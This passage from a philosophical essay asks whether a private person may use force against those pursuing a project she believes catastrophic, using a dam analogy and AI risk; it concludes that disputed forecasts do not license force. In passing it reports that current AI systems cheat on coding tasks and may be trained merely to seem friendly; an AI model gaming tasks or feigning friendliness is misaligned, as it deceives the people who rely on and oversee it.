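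The best objection to the argument from caution is that leaving the foreman alone also risks a grave wrong. On the convinced engineer's estimate, an attack with one chance in twenty of ending the project would save forty lives on average. Matheson accepts that his principle does not settle cases where refraining is itself controversial. His example is cancer research on animals, which some experts think is wrong and others think it would be wrong to abandon. He also allows that a "moral renegade" may not know that she is permitted to hold back, if she has good reason to think that moral progress depends on her. The later paper offers a weaker principle that does not apply when refraining would be a significant moral sacrifice for the agent, and letting one's neighbours drown would surely be one.

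However, few people think that a private citizen is obliged to maim a workman because of a disputed forecast. They may think she has to warn the town, but she can do that without harming him. So the third premise is more secure in the dam case than in animal research. Even if the principle does not settle the case, it does not give the engineer permission to maim him, because it can only rule acts out. She would still have to weigh forty expected lives against a one-in-five chance of crippling a harmless man, and that calculation leaves out side effects and peaceful alternatives. Caution is therefore a strong reason for most defenders to hold back, but a weaker one for an expert who is nearly sure.

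### What she could justify to the foreman

Nagel, in *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy*, separates what justifies holding a belief from what justifies using political power based on it. He thinks a believer may be adequately justified in thinking her religion is true. But she can also see that her believing it is different from its being true. If other people have no way of checking whether it is true, forcing them to live by her religion amounts to forcing them to live by her belief.

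We can extend this idea to private force:

1. Someone who deliberately injures a person needs a justification that he could not reasonably reject.
2. The engineer's justification depends on her judgement that the dam will burst.
3. Most qualified people who have studied the same measurements dispute that judgement, and it is reasonable for the foreman to trust them.
4. So he can reasonably reject her justification, and she may not injure him.

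This argument still allows ordinary self-defence, because a man who points a gun at someone, even an empty gun, can hardly object to being taken for a threat.

Althorpe describes a reply by Joseph Raz and Brian Barry, who argue that Nagel's distinction is incoherent because one cannot separate truth from belief in this way. If the engineer believes that the dam will burst, she believes it is true, and she will naturally want to act on the truth. But the judge who must ignore the confession can be certain that the defendant is guilty and still accept that her certainty does not entitle a court to punish him.

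The more serious objection is that the first premise asks too much. Nagel himself says it would be impossibly restrictive to require governments to rely only on premises that nobody could reasonably reject. Reasonable people disagree about defence, health care and the environment, and somebody has to decide what to do. His own, easier test requires you to be willing to submit your reasons to criticism and able to share the basis of your belief, so that others can judge on the same basis. You must also expect your opponents' mistake to have some explanation other than that they reject your conclusion. Nagel thinks conflicts of religious faith fail this test but most empirical disagreements pass it. The engineer can show everyone her measurements, so she seems to pass.

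But passing Nagel's test only makes a belief a suitable basis for a public decision. He is explaining when a majority may use political power, and he doesn't suggest that individuals may enforce their own conclusions. He doesn't apply his strict standard to private conduct in general either, but he holds governments to it because they coerce people, and crippling someone to stop his employer's project is an extreme form of coercion. The foreman can accept a safety law he thinks is mistaken because he had a vote and his employer can appeal. He has no similar reason to accept the judgment of whichever engineer is most alarmed. So the first premise seems too strong for governments but plausible for private people who deliberately injure someone.

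### The same permission for the other side

Some people believe that slowing AI down would itself be a catastrophe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that 170,000 people die every day and that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might be able to cure disease and ageing. He compares building it to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

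In Bostrom's simplest model, people now alive have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching it therefore increases their average life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everybody is above about 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%. The model counts only people now alive, and Bostrom thinks waiting is often worthwhile when it makes the launch safer. He is arguing about policy and does not call for force.

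Still, someone who accepted his reasoning could calculate that a year's delay costs up to 62 million lives. That makes possible an argument from symmetry:

1. If a justified belief in a contested catastrophe permits force against the people who seem to be causing it, it does so whichever catastrophe the belief is about.
2. Some people believe, just as steadfastly, that delaying AI will cost millions of lives.
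3. So if people who fear AI may use force against those who build it, people who fear delay may use force against those who slow it down.
4. No acceptable rule would let both sides attack each other over a question that neither has settled.
5. So a justified belief in a contested catastrophe does not permit force.

Each side thinks the other is making a serious mistake. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the position that Bostrom takes abhorrent, and writes that at 58 he may not reach 65 because AI could kill him first. *The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that sets out the reasoning of those who support delay, accepts that delay may shorten the lives of people now alive, but treats that as negligible compared with reducing existential risk. So part of the dispute is about how much future generations matter, which no measurement will settle.

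The best objection to the argument from symmetry comes from the steadfast view itself. On Kelly's original version, only the side that judged the evidence correctly would have a justified belief, so only that side would gain a permission to harm. This is a good objection to the second premise if "just as steadfastly" means "with equal justification". But both sides would think they had judged correctly, so both would use the rule, and the fact that one side was misapplying it would not make their victims any safer. The argument therefore gives us a strong reason not to adopt such a rule, but it does not prove that everyone who acted on it would be acting wrongly.

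Someone might also object that people who delay AI don't kill anybody and at most prevent a rescue. That difference matters, but it may not be decisive, because a man who holds back a lifeguard can be responsible for a drowning. People who fear delay could compare its supporters to that man.

The symmetry between the two sides matters only when qualified people who have studied the evidence disagree about whether there is an attack at all. If sincerity on both sides were enough, the argument would wrongly imply that people may not resist an invader who honestly thinks he is defending his country. The argument doesn't apply to that case, because any competent observer can see whose army has crossed the border.

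### Manufactured doubt

A rule that disagreement forbids defence seems to let anyone who can create disagreement block defence. From the 1950s, American tobacco companies paid for research and publicity meant to make the link between smoking and cancer look unsettled. A 1969 memo at Brown & Williamson, one of the companies, included the line "Doubt is our product." In 2006 a federal judge found that the major companies had conspired to deceive the public. If the company raising the dam could protect itself from the town by hiring sceptical engineers, it would have a strong reason to hire them.

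None of the arguments requires people to give weight to opinions that someone paid for. The principle in the later paper on moral caution does not apply if a person has a justified explanation of the dissenters' belief other than that they are well placed to know. Under Nagel's test, a person may also appeal to identifiable errors. In *How to Stand Your Ground in the Face of Moral Disagreement*, Fakhri (2021) argues that you must substantially revise a belief only if your reasons for thinking that your opponent is your peer are about as strong as your reasons for thinking that he has made a mistake. Evidence that a company paid an engineer to reach a conclusion weakens the reasons for thinking he is a peer.

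The resident can check whether the disagreement remains after she excludes the engineers who have something to gain from it. If the company is paying thirty of the ninety, sixty independent engineers still disagree with the ten. She would have to discredit eighty of the ninety to make the two sides equal in number. Even then, the pooled chance of a burst would be about 25% if she took the arithmetic mean of the remaining estimates, and 6.6% if she took the geometric mean of their odds. Only the first is above the 17% that the illustrative calculation required.

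A few paid engineers are therefore not enough to show that a dispute is fake. Neither is a financial interest, since the company's engineers may also know the most about the dam. In AI, too, many doubters do not work for the companies that could profit from playing down the danger.

Even when the doubt is manufactured, the natural remedy is public action. Lawsuits and leaks exposed the tobacco companies' private documents, and governments have restricted smoking and advertising without needing the companies to agree that cigarettes cause cancer. If disagreement rules out only private force, manufacturing doubt does not make inspections or laws impermissible. The later paper on moral caution adds that the principle cannot settle whether to legislate when experts disagree about both having a ban and not having one. That leaves the decision to ordinary politics.

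The case would be harder if the company had also bought the regulator and the courts, because some peaceful alternatives would be gone. The resident could reply that her opponents had not earned the protection that honest disagreement provides. But she would need good evidence of the corruption, because people can manufacture alarm as well as doubt. If private fear were enough to permit force, anyone who could frighten a few people badly enough could endanger others.

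### The burden on people who impose a disputed risk

The townspeople can complain that these arguments put a heavy burden on someone who wants to stop the dam and none on the company building it. The company is also acting on a disputed judgement. If the ten are right, it may drown people who never agreed to the risk, and even the ninety engineers' estimate implies five expected deaths.

The complaint is sound, because the same arguments apply to the company. The later paper on moral caution describes Vlad, who operates a car crusher in a junkyard. His friend Lola screams that her daughter has climbed into the next car, while another friend, Marco, is quite sure that she hasn't. Even if the girl isn't inside, Vlad must not crush the car until he finds out. The company is in much the same position. It can leave the wall as it is while someone investigates, and unless the town urgently needs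 the water, nobody thinks that would be wrong.

AI developers can answer that they have no such safe option, because people will die of diseases that AI might have cured. Bostrom's comparison with surgery makes this point well, but a surgeon normally needs the patient's consent, and a developer cannot get consent from everyone on Earth. A developer who thinks the benefits justify the risk therefore owes other people an explanation they can check. The developer should publish the evidence, let independent experts test the systems, and accept that a public authority may say no. The more people a project could harm, the less reasonable it is to let those who profit from it be the only judges of its safety.

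A good objection to developers does not give anyone permission to harm them, though their critics sometimes treat it as if it did. Suppose a landlord refuses to have a boiler inspected, although some heating engineers think it might explode. He is wronging his tenants, and they may complain, withhold rent where the law allows it, or ask a court to order an inspection, but they may not injure him.

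Theories of liability support this distinction. Bowen and Goodrich (2025), in *In defense of no one*, reject the view that people are liable to defensive harm only if they threaten to wrong someone, in favour of the view that people are liable only if they would be acting impermissibly, all things considered. Both views state a necessary condition, so even if raising the dam is impermissible, the other conditions on defensive force still apply.

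### What she may do about the dam

If the steadfast view is right, the convinced engineer may keep her belief, and she should keep testing it. Fakhri suggests that, besides holding firm or giving in, someone facing disagreement can look for better reasons to think the other person is mistaken. An engineer who is 80% sure and has time can commission another test of the rock.

She and the resident may warn the town, sue the company and ask the regulator to stop the work. The regulator may order a halt even though ninety engineers think the dam is probably safe, because it does not need unanimity to decide that protecting a thousand lives justifies a few months' delay. The company ought to accept an outside review before it fills the reservoir, whether or not anyone requires it to.

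Neither woman may injure the foreman as things stand. The case against the resident is stronger, because she should not even believe that he is dangerous. The engineer has a reply to the argument from caution, but she still cannot justify the injury to him. She would also be relying on a rule that she would not want her opponents to use. If she proved that the company had bought the ninety, these arguments would lose most of their force, but she would still have to show that injuring him would stop the project and that no milder measure could.

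None of the three arguments refutes the objectivist, who would still permit the attack if the dam really is going to burst and the other conditions hold. But that permission depends on facts the attacker cannot establish, and the foreman has good reason to object to her harming him on the chance that she is right.

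## What happens when many people each act on their own estimate?

A thousand people live below the dam, and any one of them could attack the foreman. Suppose the dam is sound and each resident independently has a 0.1% chance of wrongly becoming certain that it will burst. The chance that nobody makes this mistake is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so there is about a 63% chance that at least one resident will. If certainty is enough to justify force, somebody will probably attack an innocent man, even though each resident is 99.9% reliable. Cutting his risk to 1% would require each resident to have no more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of making the mistake.

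### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is the wild rabbit in Australia. Many people could have introduced rabbits there in the mid-nineteenth century, and it took only one, the landowner Thomas Austin, who thought in 1859 that a few would do little harm.

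In their model, *N* people can each undertake some initiative, whatever the others do. Its true value to everyone is *V*, which may be negative. Nobody knows *V*, so each person forms an estimate that equals *V* plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is no larger than *x*. One person correctly holds back from a bad initiative with probability *F*(−*V*), so the chance that at least one of the *N* goes ahead is

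1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

If *V* is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single person goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 97% with twenty.

The model assumes that everyone wants the common good, nobody is biased towards acting, errors are independent, and the initiative is worth the same whoever undertakes it. The bad result comes entirely from letting the most favourable estimate decide. Real cases may be worse. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigners for AI welfare, points out that people who make more errors or tolerate more risk will act alone more often, and that people tend to overrate their own ideas.

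People do not seem to correct for the unilateralist's curse by instinct. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments, some with doctors, judges, elected policymakers and AI researchers. Participants who could impose a risky event on everyone often did so when it looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. Fear of being solely responsible for a bad outcome discouraged them, but it made a real difference only when few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high. That fear may therefore do little to prevent an attack on a foreman, since a great many people could carry one out.

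### Why the person who acts is probably wrong

Economists noticed a similar problem at auctions, called the winner's curse. If several companies bid for an oil field and each makes an honest estimate of its value, the company that overestimates most will tend to win and pay too much. A sensible bidder corrects for this by asking what the field is probably worth if everybody else thinks it is worth less.

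Bidders often fail to do this. *Cursed Rationalizability (2026)* reproduces figures from a 1994 experiment by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman, in which buyers offered sellers 3.78 on average when the best offer was about 3.00. In a version where buyers did not need to do this, they offered 2.03 when the best offer was 2.00, so carelessness alone does not explain the overbidding.

The same selection applies to estimates of danger. Suppose the evidence at the dam supports a 1% chance of a burst, and a hundred honest engineers estimate it independently. Their estimates are too high as often as too low, and their errors have a standard deviation of a factor of four in the odds. The highest estimate will typically be about 25%. With a thousand engineers, it would typically be nearly 50%. An alarming estimate can appear without anyone being foolish or dishonest, and the person who holds it will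 have reasons that seem good to her.

Being alone in wanting to act is therefore evidence of a mistake. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates the chance that a lone dissenter is right when everyone is equally likely to judge correctly. If an act is as likely to be good as bad, and each of fifteen people judges it correctly 75% of the time, a person who thinks it is good when the other fourteen think it is bad has about a one in 1.6 million chance of being right. In a group of three, where two people disagree with her, the chance is one in four.

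The resident can object that she knows only that none of her neighbours has attacked the foreman, not what they think. Some might share her fear but be too timid to act, or be waiting for somebody else to do it. That makes their restraint weaker evidence that the dam is safe. But many of them may hold back because they think an attack would be wrong or would not work, and that is evidence against attacking. Nine of the ten alarmed engineers share a 50% estimate and have left the foreman alone. Someone who shares their estimate and wants to attack him is an outlier on some other part of the question, such as whether an attack would be right or would work.

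### Requiring several people to agree

Suppose twenty people are watching the dam, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly becoming certain that it will burst. If any one of them may act alone, the chance of a mistaken attack is 64%. The table shows how that chance falls if a fixed number of them must agree first. It also shows how often the group would respond to a real danger that each member had a 40% chance of recognising.

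| Number who must agree | Chance of acting on a false threat | Chance of acting on a real threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | Almost 100% |
| 2 | 26% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 0.26% | 95% |
| 11 | About one in two billion | 13% |

Requiring a majority to agree almost eliminates false alarms, but it would also miss most real dangers that are hard to see. Requiring five does much better here, but only if somebody chooses the twenty before anyone knows their opinions, because a person who searches a whole country for four others who agree with her will find them even if the dam is safe.

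The figure of one in two billion also depends heavily on the errors being independent. If there is a 1% chance that all twenty trust the same faulty report, the chance that a majority is wrong is at least 1%, about twenty million times higher. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that many expert panels are in this position, because their members all rely on one shared body of evidence. If that evidence is misleading, adding more experts does not help.

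Even a moderate correlation between votes limits how much adding voters can reduce error. According to *Odds Law (2026)*, if the correlation is 0.1, the result of a vote among a thousand people is about as variable as one among ten independent voters. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents (2026)* gives a formula for how often the majority is wrong in an infinitely large group. If each member is wrong 5% of the time and the correlation between their underlying judgements is 0.5, the majority is still wrong 1% of the time.

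Correlation between people's judgments makes a mistaken attack by one person less likely. If all twenty people always reached the same judgment, the chance that at least one was wrong would drop from 64% to 5%. The curse is therefore worst when people judge independently, which is also when a vote would help most.

### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this situation should become less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways to comply.

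People can share their evidence and reasons before anybody acts. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its dangers, and the pause held until a conference produced guidelines the next year. But discussion may not end a disagreement, and the engineers at the dam have already discussed theirs.

Someone who cannot consult the others should assume that they have all declined to act, because her choice makes no difference if anyone else acts. She should then act only if doing so still looks good on that assumption. In one version of the model, where both the true values and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, each person should act only if her estimate is above 0.54 when there are two people, or above 1 when there are four.

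If everybody followed this advice and held back, nobody could infer their opinions from their restraint, and each person would again have a reason to trust her own. The LessWrong essay's solution is for people who favour the act to go ahead only some of the time, at random. With fifteen people who are each right 75% of the time, the probability of going ahead should be about 15%. By the essay's formulas, this reduces the chance of a harmful act from 99% to about 43%, while a majority vote would reduce it to below 2%. Random action might suit a decision about publishing a paper, but a resident could hardly justify to the foreman an attack that she had decided on at random.

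The third way lets people keep their beliefs but asks them to defer in their actions. They might obey existing laws, hold a vote, or act only if they think a vote would support them. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that only the tallest person may decide would remove the bias, because height has nothing to do with optimism. Deferring to the law also reduces the number of people whose mistakes can hurt somebody. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants an international ban on building superintelligence, similarly values lawful force because it comes from a few sources whose rules people can learn.

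Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among only those able to act may leave out people who never acquired the means because they thought the act was a bad idea. A poll of only the residents who have armed themselves would have this defect. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone the act would affect, which at the dam would include the foreman. A vote corrects only for the tendency of people with the most extreme estimates to be the ones who act. It cannot make the foreman liable to defensive harm, and if he is harmless, the town wrongs him by maiming him even after a vote in favor.

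### Dissenters, captured groups and vetoes

Lone dissenters have sometimes been right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions about Vietnam, although most people with access presumably thought nobody should. They reply that we may remember such people's successes better than their failures, and that a wider vote might have supported Ellsberg. They also concede that the unilateralist's curse may have done good on balance in the past, when pressures to conform were too strong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis and the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, and argues that a general principle of conformity would be another obstacle to progress.

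These examples give the resident little support. Schindler and Tubman acted against harms that were plainly happening, so they didn't need a forecast. Semmelweis wanted doctors to wash their hands, which could be tested at little risk to anyone. Petrov, on duty in 1983 when a warning system reported American missiles, is famous for judging that the threat was not real.

A stronger objection is that groups can be captured. One reader of that essay imagines that 90% of a population takes its opinion from a single guru, so that any act he dislikes looks unilateral. Deferring to institutions has the same weakness, and Bostrom and colleagues accept that the procedures may be biased. The reader proposes that people form their own views freely but draw on many views when choosing important actions. This protects dissent without licensing each dissenter to use force, but it does little to help someone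 who believes that every available body is corrupt. She would have reason to look for an honest one elsewhere, such as a foreign court or an outside inspector, before relying on her own judgement.

The model also applies in reverse, when one person can block a good act. Each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution, so the member that rates it lowest decides whether it passes. If twenty regulators must all agree to stop a dangerous dam, and each independently has a 95% chance of judging correctly, there is a 64% chance that at least one will wrongly refuse. Requiring unanimity before a government may act on a contested threat would therefore be a mistake.

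An attack on a project is also a kind of veto, because a resident who stops the dam by force imposes the most pessimistic estimate in town on everybody. But the company's estimate may be an outlier too. If a hundred companies could build the dam and estimated the risk the way the engineers did in the earlier illustration, the lowest estimate would typically be about 0.03%, far below the 1% that the evidence supported, and the company that made it would be the most likely to build.

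Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that institutions already control the curse in many areas. A chemist need not worry much about promoting a drug that turns out to be harmful, because later trials exist to catch such errors. The curse matters most for rare disasters, areas with weak or captured regulation, and new inventions, and he gives future AI as a case that combines all three. Developers therefore have a strong reason not to rely on their own view of the risk. A private attacker has at least as strong a reason, because no later trial would catch her mistake before she hurt someone.

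### Estimates far above the median

Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 80% when the median qualified estimate is 0.5% may be the only person who has understood the evidence, or she may be the outlier that random error was bound to produce in a large group. How far she should lower her estimate depends on how many others have judged the question, how independently they did so, and whether they have seen all her evidence. If she has found a crack in the rock that they missed, their lower estimates are weak evidence against hers until she shows it to them.

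If she publishes her outlying estimate, the other ninety-nine engineers can look for a mistake in it or discover their own, and the town gains a warning it might otherwise have missed. Publishing on her own judgement can also do harm, as the example of the rabbits suggests of irreversible acts. A false alarm might empty the town, but people can correct it. If she injures the foreman instead, the harm to him is done before anyone else has checked her estimate.

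## Are risk estimates formed in a close-knit community reasonable?

A resident who thinks the dam will burst has probably discussed it for months with neighbours who think so too. Their agreement makes her more confident in an estimate she might have doubted on her own. Whether she should trust that estimate depends on how the group formed and how its members treat outsiders.

### Missing voices and distrusted voices

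C. Thi Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* distinguishes two kinds of closed group. An epistemic bubble is a network that leaves out relevant voices, often by accident. Someone whose friends are all professors of aesthetics will hear about every new opera but may miss the news that her country is sliding into fascism. An echo chamber is a group whose members have learned to distrust outsiders. If the resident is in a bubble, she has never heard the ninety engineers' reasons, and meeting a few of them might change her mind. If she is in an echo chamber, she has heard their reasons but thinks they are lying, so more meetings may only make her surer.

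Even a bubble can make people too confident. Nguyen imagines someone who believes in the Paleo diet and chooses whom to trust by whether they share that belief. Their agreement should then count for very little. In the dam example, suppose each person, judging alone, has a 60% chance of deciding that the dam is dangerous if it is, and a 10% chance if it isn't. If the resident picks five neighbours at random and all five independently call it dangerous, the odds that it is dangerous rise by a factor of 7,776. If she met the five at a group for people who already feared the dam, their agreement should hardly change her estimate, because a town of a thousand would have five such people whether or not the dam was dangerous.

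Endre Begby, another philosopher, describes how a speaker can discredit critics before they speak. Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, quotes the typical formula: "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p". One of the ten engineers might warn the resident that the ninety will tell her the rock is sound. When one of the ninety does, she hears only what she expected, and she may trust the engineer who predicted it a little more. She shouldn't, because the ninety have been saying so in public for two years and anyone could have predicted it.

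The trick works because it relies on a sensible habit. Begby (2021) points out in *Evidential Preemption* that if we are right to take someone's word, we are normally right to assume that she has considered a fair sample of the evidence. The hearer therefore has some reason to think that the engineer has already dealt with the objection. Such warnings can also be honest, as when a doctor tells a patient to expect frightening claims about a vaccine and explains why they are wrong. The patient can check that explanation, whereas he would have nothing to check if the doctor had only said that the critics were fools.

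Nguyen gives a real example of where such distrust can lead. In 2016 a member of an American online forum believed its story that powerful people were running a child-trafficking ring from a restaurant. He went there armed, found no captive children and gave himself up. Other members decided he must be a paid actor. He was more open to evidence than they were, but he looked for it only after he had endangered innocent people.

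### Reasoning well from bad sources

That man may have reasoned sensibly from what he had read on the forum. Nguyen's clearest example is a teenager whose parents, teachers and family friends all belong to an echo chamber. She seeks out new sources, checks each supposed expert against what she already believes, and rejects those who contradict it. These are good habits, but in her situation they take her further from the truth.

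Nguyen is responding to Quassim Cassam, who attributes such beliefs to bad character. Cassam's fictional Oliver thinks the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job because he is gullible and closed-minded. Nguyen accepts that some people are like Oliver, but the teenager has none of his faults, and Nguyen holds the group responsible for much of what she believes. To escape, she would have to suspend nearly all her beliefs and start again, giving every source equal consideration. Nguyen doubts that we can demand this of her, because nothing she has learned gives her a reason to begin. He is less forgiving of adults who abandon good sources for the comfort of belonging, and of people in bubbles, who only need to look at other sources.

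So the teenager may be blameless. But suppose she grows up and plans to injure the foreman. The case for saying that she owes him a search outside her group goes like this:

1. Whether we can blame her for a belief depends on what we could fairly expect of someone with her upbringing and sources.
2. Whether she may injure the foreman also depends on what he can demand of anyone who is about to hurt him.
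3. He had no say in who taught her, and she is the one choosing to act, so he can demand that she check the danger with people who have no reason to agree with her group.
4. So she can be blameless for the belief and still not be permitted to act on it.

One objection is that this demand is useless because she will discount whatever the outsiders tell her. She may, but she can believe everything she has heard in the echo chamber and still not attack the foreman. If her group has left her unable to run a check that could show the group is wrong, she has a further reason to hold back.

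A harder objection comes from Nguyen's own example of an anti-Nazi in Germany as the Nazis rose to power. He was right to think that most people around him were corrupt and hostile, and his distrust would have looked much like the teenager's. A rule that he must defer to outsiders would have required him to give up a true belief. But he could search outside the group without having to accept the majority's view. He could see the persecution for himself, and foreign newspapers reported it, whereas nobody can see the dam's collapse in this way.

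The teenager's case also shows why judging her by her evidence is too loose a standard. If her evidence is just whatever she has heard, a leader can make it permissible for his followers to hurt people by lying to them. An evidence-based standard therefore has to include a duty to inquire. How she formed her beliefs and how hard it would have been to leave the group then affect only how much we blame her. Unless permission to harm depends on the facts alone, it depends on whether people with no stake in the group's view have examined its claim, and on what they found.

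### Is the AI safety community insular?

Critics say that estimates of the risk of catastrophe from AI come from such a closed group. The main academic study is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues. They studied how people who work on AI safety maintain a community through social, intellectual and organisational practices. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes their method as ethnography, which means studying a group by observing its ordinary life.

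Ahmed said on Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that her team began with the grants of the FTX Future Fund, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange that later went bankrupt, then analysed web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping circles had merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The circles include effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority. Recruitment and research reinforce each other in this community. Newcomers tend to read the same few books, and members often post research on forums without peer review and quickly build on one another's work.

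This is good evidence of a tight network but weaker evidence of an echo chamber, because people can share books, funders and forums without regarding outsiders as dishonest. Explaining how a community spreads an idea also does not show that the idea is false. In an interview for Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed was as interested in how outsiders get involved as in how insiders shut them out. Some computer science professors, for instance, took the fund's money to buy time for research without asking what the donors believed.

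Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives details that fit Nguyen's account. Many AI safety researchers in London and the San Francisco area live with, date and work with one another. One forum requires new members to earn the trust of existing ones, and working on the subject professionally is not enough. The AI professor David Krueger collected researchers' reasons for avoiding ordinary academic venues, and one was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Much of the field's funding comes from a few donors linked to effective altruism. The largest, Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, so it has paid for some criticism of the field it supports.

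Most of this describes a bubble, and experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) gave a similar account. They said that people who work on AI safety and people who work on AI ethics (harms such as discrimination) are divided mostly by a lack of access to each other's knowledge and contacts, rather than by disagreement about what matters.

The charge that comes closest to an echo chamber is in an essay by three founders of Mechanize, an AI start-up. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, attack a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI built with present methods will develop alien goals and kill everyone. Their main argument has four steps:

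1. A theory about future AI is credible only if it also makes predictions about the systems we have now, which we can test.
2. Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behaviour by present systems, such as cheating on coding tasks, as support for their theory.
3. They don't count friendly behaviour against it, because companies train AI to seem friendly.
4. So no observation of present systems could count against the theory.

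They write that a colleague who brings biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but that nobody should believe this without specific evidence. They also call the misbehaviour in the book's examples human rather than alien, and compare the book's method to theology.

If Yudkowsky and Soares reason that way, the second and third steps identify a real fault, because people who accept only favourable evidence cannot discover that they are wrong. But friendliness in a system trained to be friendly is weak evidence about its goals, just as good manners in a job interview are weak evidence about character. It is still evidence, and anyone who expected disaster should lower their estimate a little when it keeps turning up. The essay also concerns one extreme thesis, whereas a researcher who puts the risk at 10% and says what would raise or lower it has made a testable claim. The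 essay also predates the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which gave both sides newer evidence to argue about.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told AFP that "extinction risk" rhetoric radicalises the most vulnerable people. The Straits Times published the report as *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech's figureheads* after an attack in April 2026. If she is right, people who publish high estimates have a reason to be careful about how they do it, but the estimates could still be accurate. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) examine the tacit assumptions behind fears of extinction, and want less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how people build AI into society. A close-knit group is bad at noticing tacit assumptions because its members have little reason to question them.

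### How far concern has spread

Defenders of the community reply that people outside it now share the worry. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. The idea is also older than the community. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that machines might come to dominate people.

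These people's agreement is evidence to the extent that they judged the question for themselves. Hinton and Bengio made their reputations long before they took up this cause. But the third winner of the award, Yann LeCun, who has known both for decades, rejects the fear, so eminent scientists are divided too. Company leaders' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In Hendrix's interview, Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement and now criticises it, says that two founders of the AI company DeepMind had a long history in the same circles before they started it. If so, their agreement does not come from outside the community.

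The best evidence that moderate risk estimates don't depend on the community comes from surveys of ordinary AI researchers. Most of them had never studied the question closely, yet their median estimate was 5% or 10%. Estimates of 50% or more come from a much smaller group of people who are more likely to know one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

The community also airs its disputes in public. A reader who liked the Mechanize essay reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, where others argued over it. In 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) held a contest for arguments that might change its views on AI risk and received 135 entries. It separately gave the Forecasting Research Institute a $75,000 prize for its report on the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters were far less worried than the specialists. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024)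 asked specialists what big mistakes the community had made, and asked them to answer without deferring to other people's opinions.

A community that pays its critics is probably not an echo chamber in Nguyen's strict sense. But a group's leading members can argue vigorously while its newest members hear only one side. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post on the same forum, makes this point about student and outreach groups, where some participants may believe in the danger without having met a strong counterargument. In the replies to the Mechanize essay, one reader remarked that Yudkowsky had anticipated the demand for empirical evidence years ago. This is close to Begby's formula, because it doesn't explain why the demand is mistaken. Another reader gave a reason an opponent could examine, arguing that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in systems more capable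 than today's.

### AI companies

People at AI companies constantly hear from critics, so they are unlikely to be in a bubble about the danger. Their problem is more likely to be wrong assumptions about the critics. Jenna Burrell, who edited the journal issue that included Ahmed's study, complained in Hendrix's interview that defenders of the industry use "optimism" to shut down conversation, and others described how defenders cast critics as Luddites. Someone who expects every objection to come from people who fear technology can dismiss objections without considering them.

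The companies also filter what their own researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff check papers for unflattering implications, and that people avoid projects they don't expect to be approved. A former researcher there said there is a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. These are anonymous accounts of one company, and they may not be typical. If they are accurate, outsiders see too few worrying results, and so do the company's own staff, because researchers avoid the work that would produce them.

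Employees are also a selected group. People who think the work is intolerably dangerous tend to leave or never apply, so we should expect those who stay to agree, whether or not they are right. Employees' pay, shares and standing also depend on the risk being tolerable. The founders of Mechanize have the same interest, while safety researchers have the opposite one, because their grants depend on the risk being serious. These motives don't show that anyone's estimate is wrong, but they are reasons to ask each group for arguments that someone without its interests could check.

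Insularity in AI safety could push estimates of the risk down as well as up. For example, an evaluator whose partner or housemate works at the company she is testing may find it awkward to publish a damning result.

### Testing one's own group

A good research team and an echo chamber may both seem earnest and well informed to their members, so a member cannot rely on that impression to judge her group's risk estimates. She can ask more specific questions instead.

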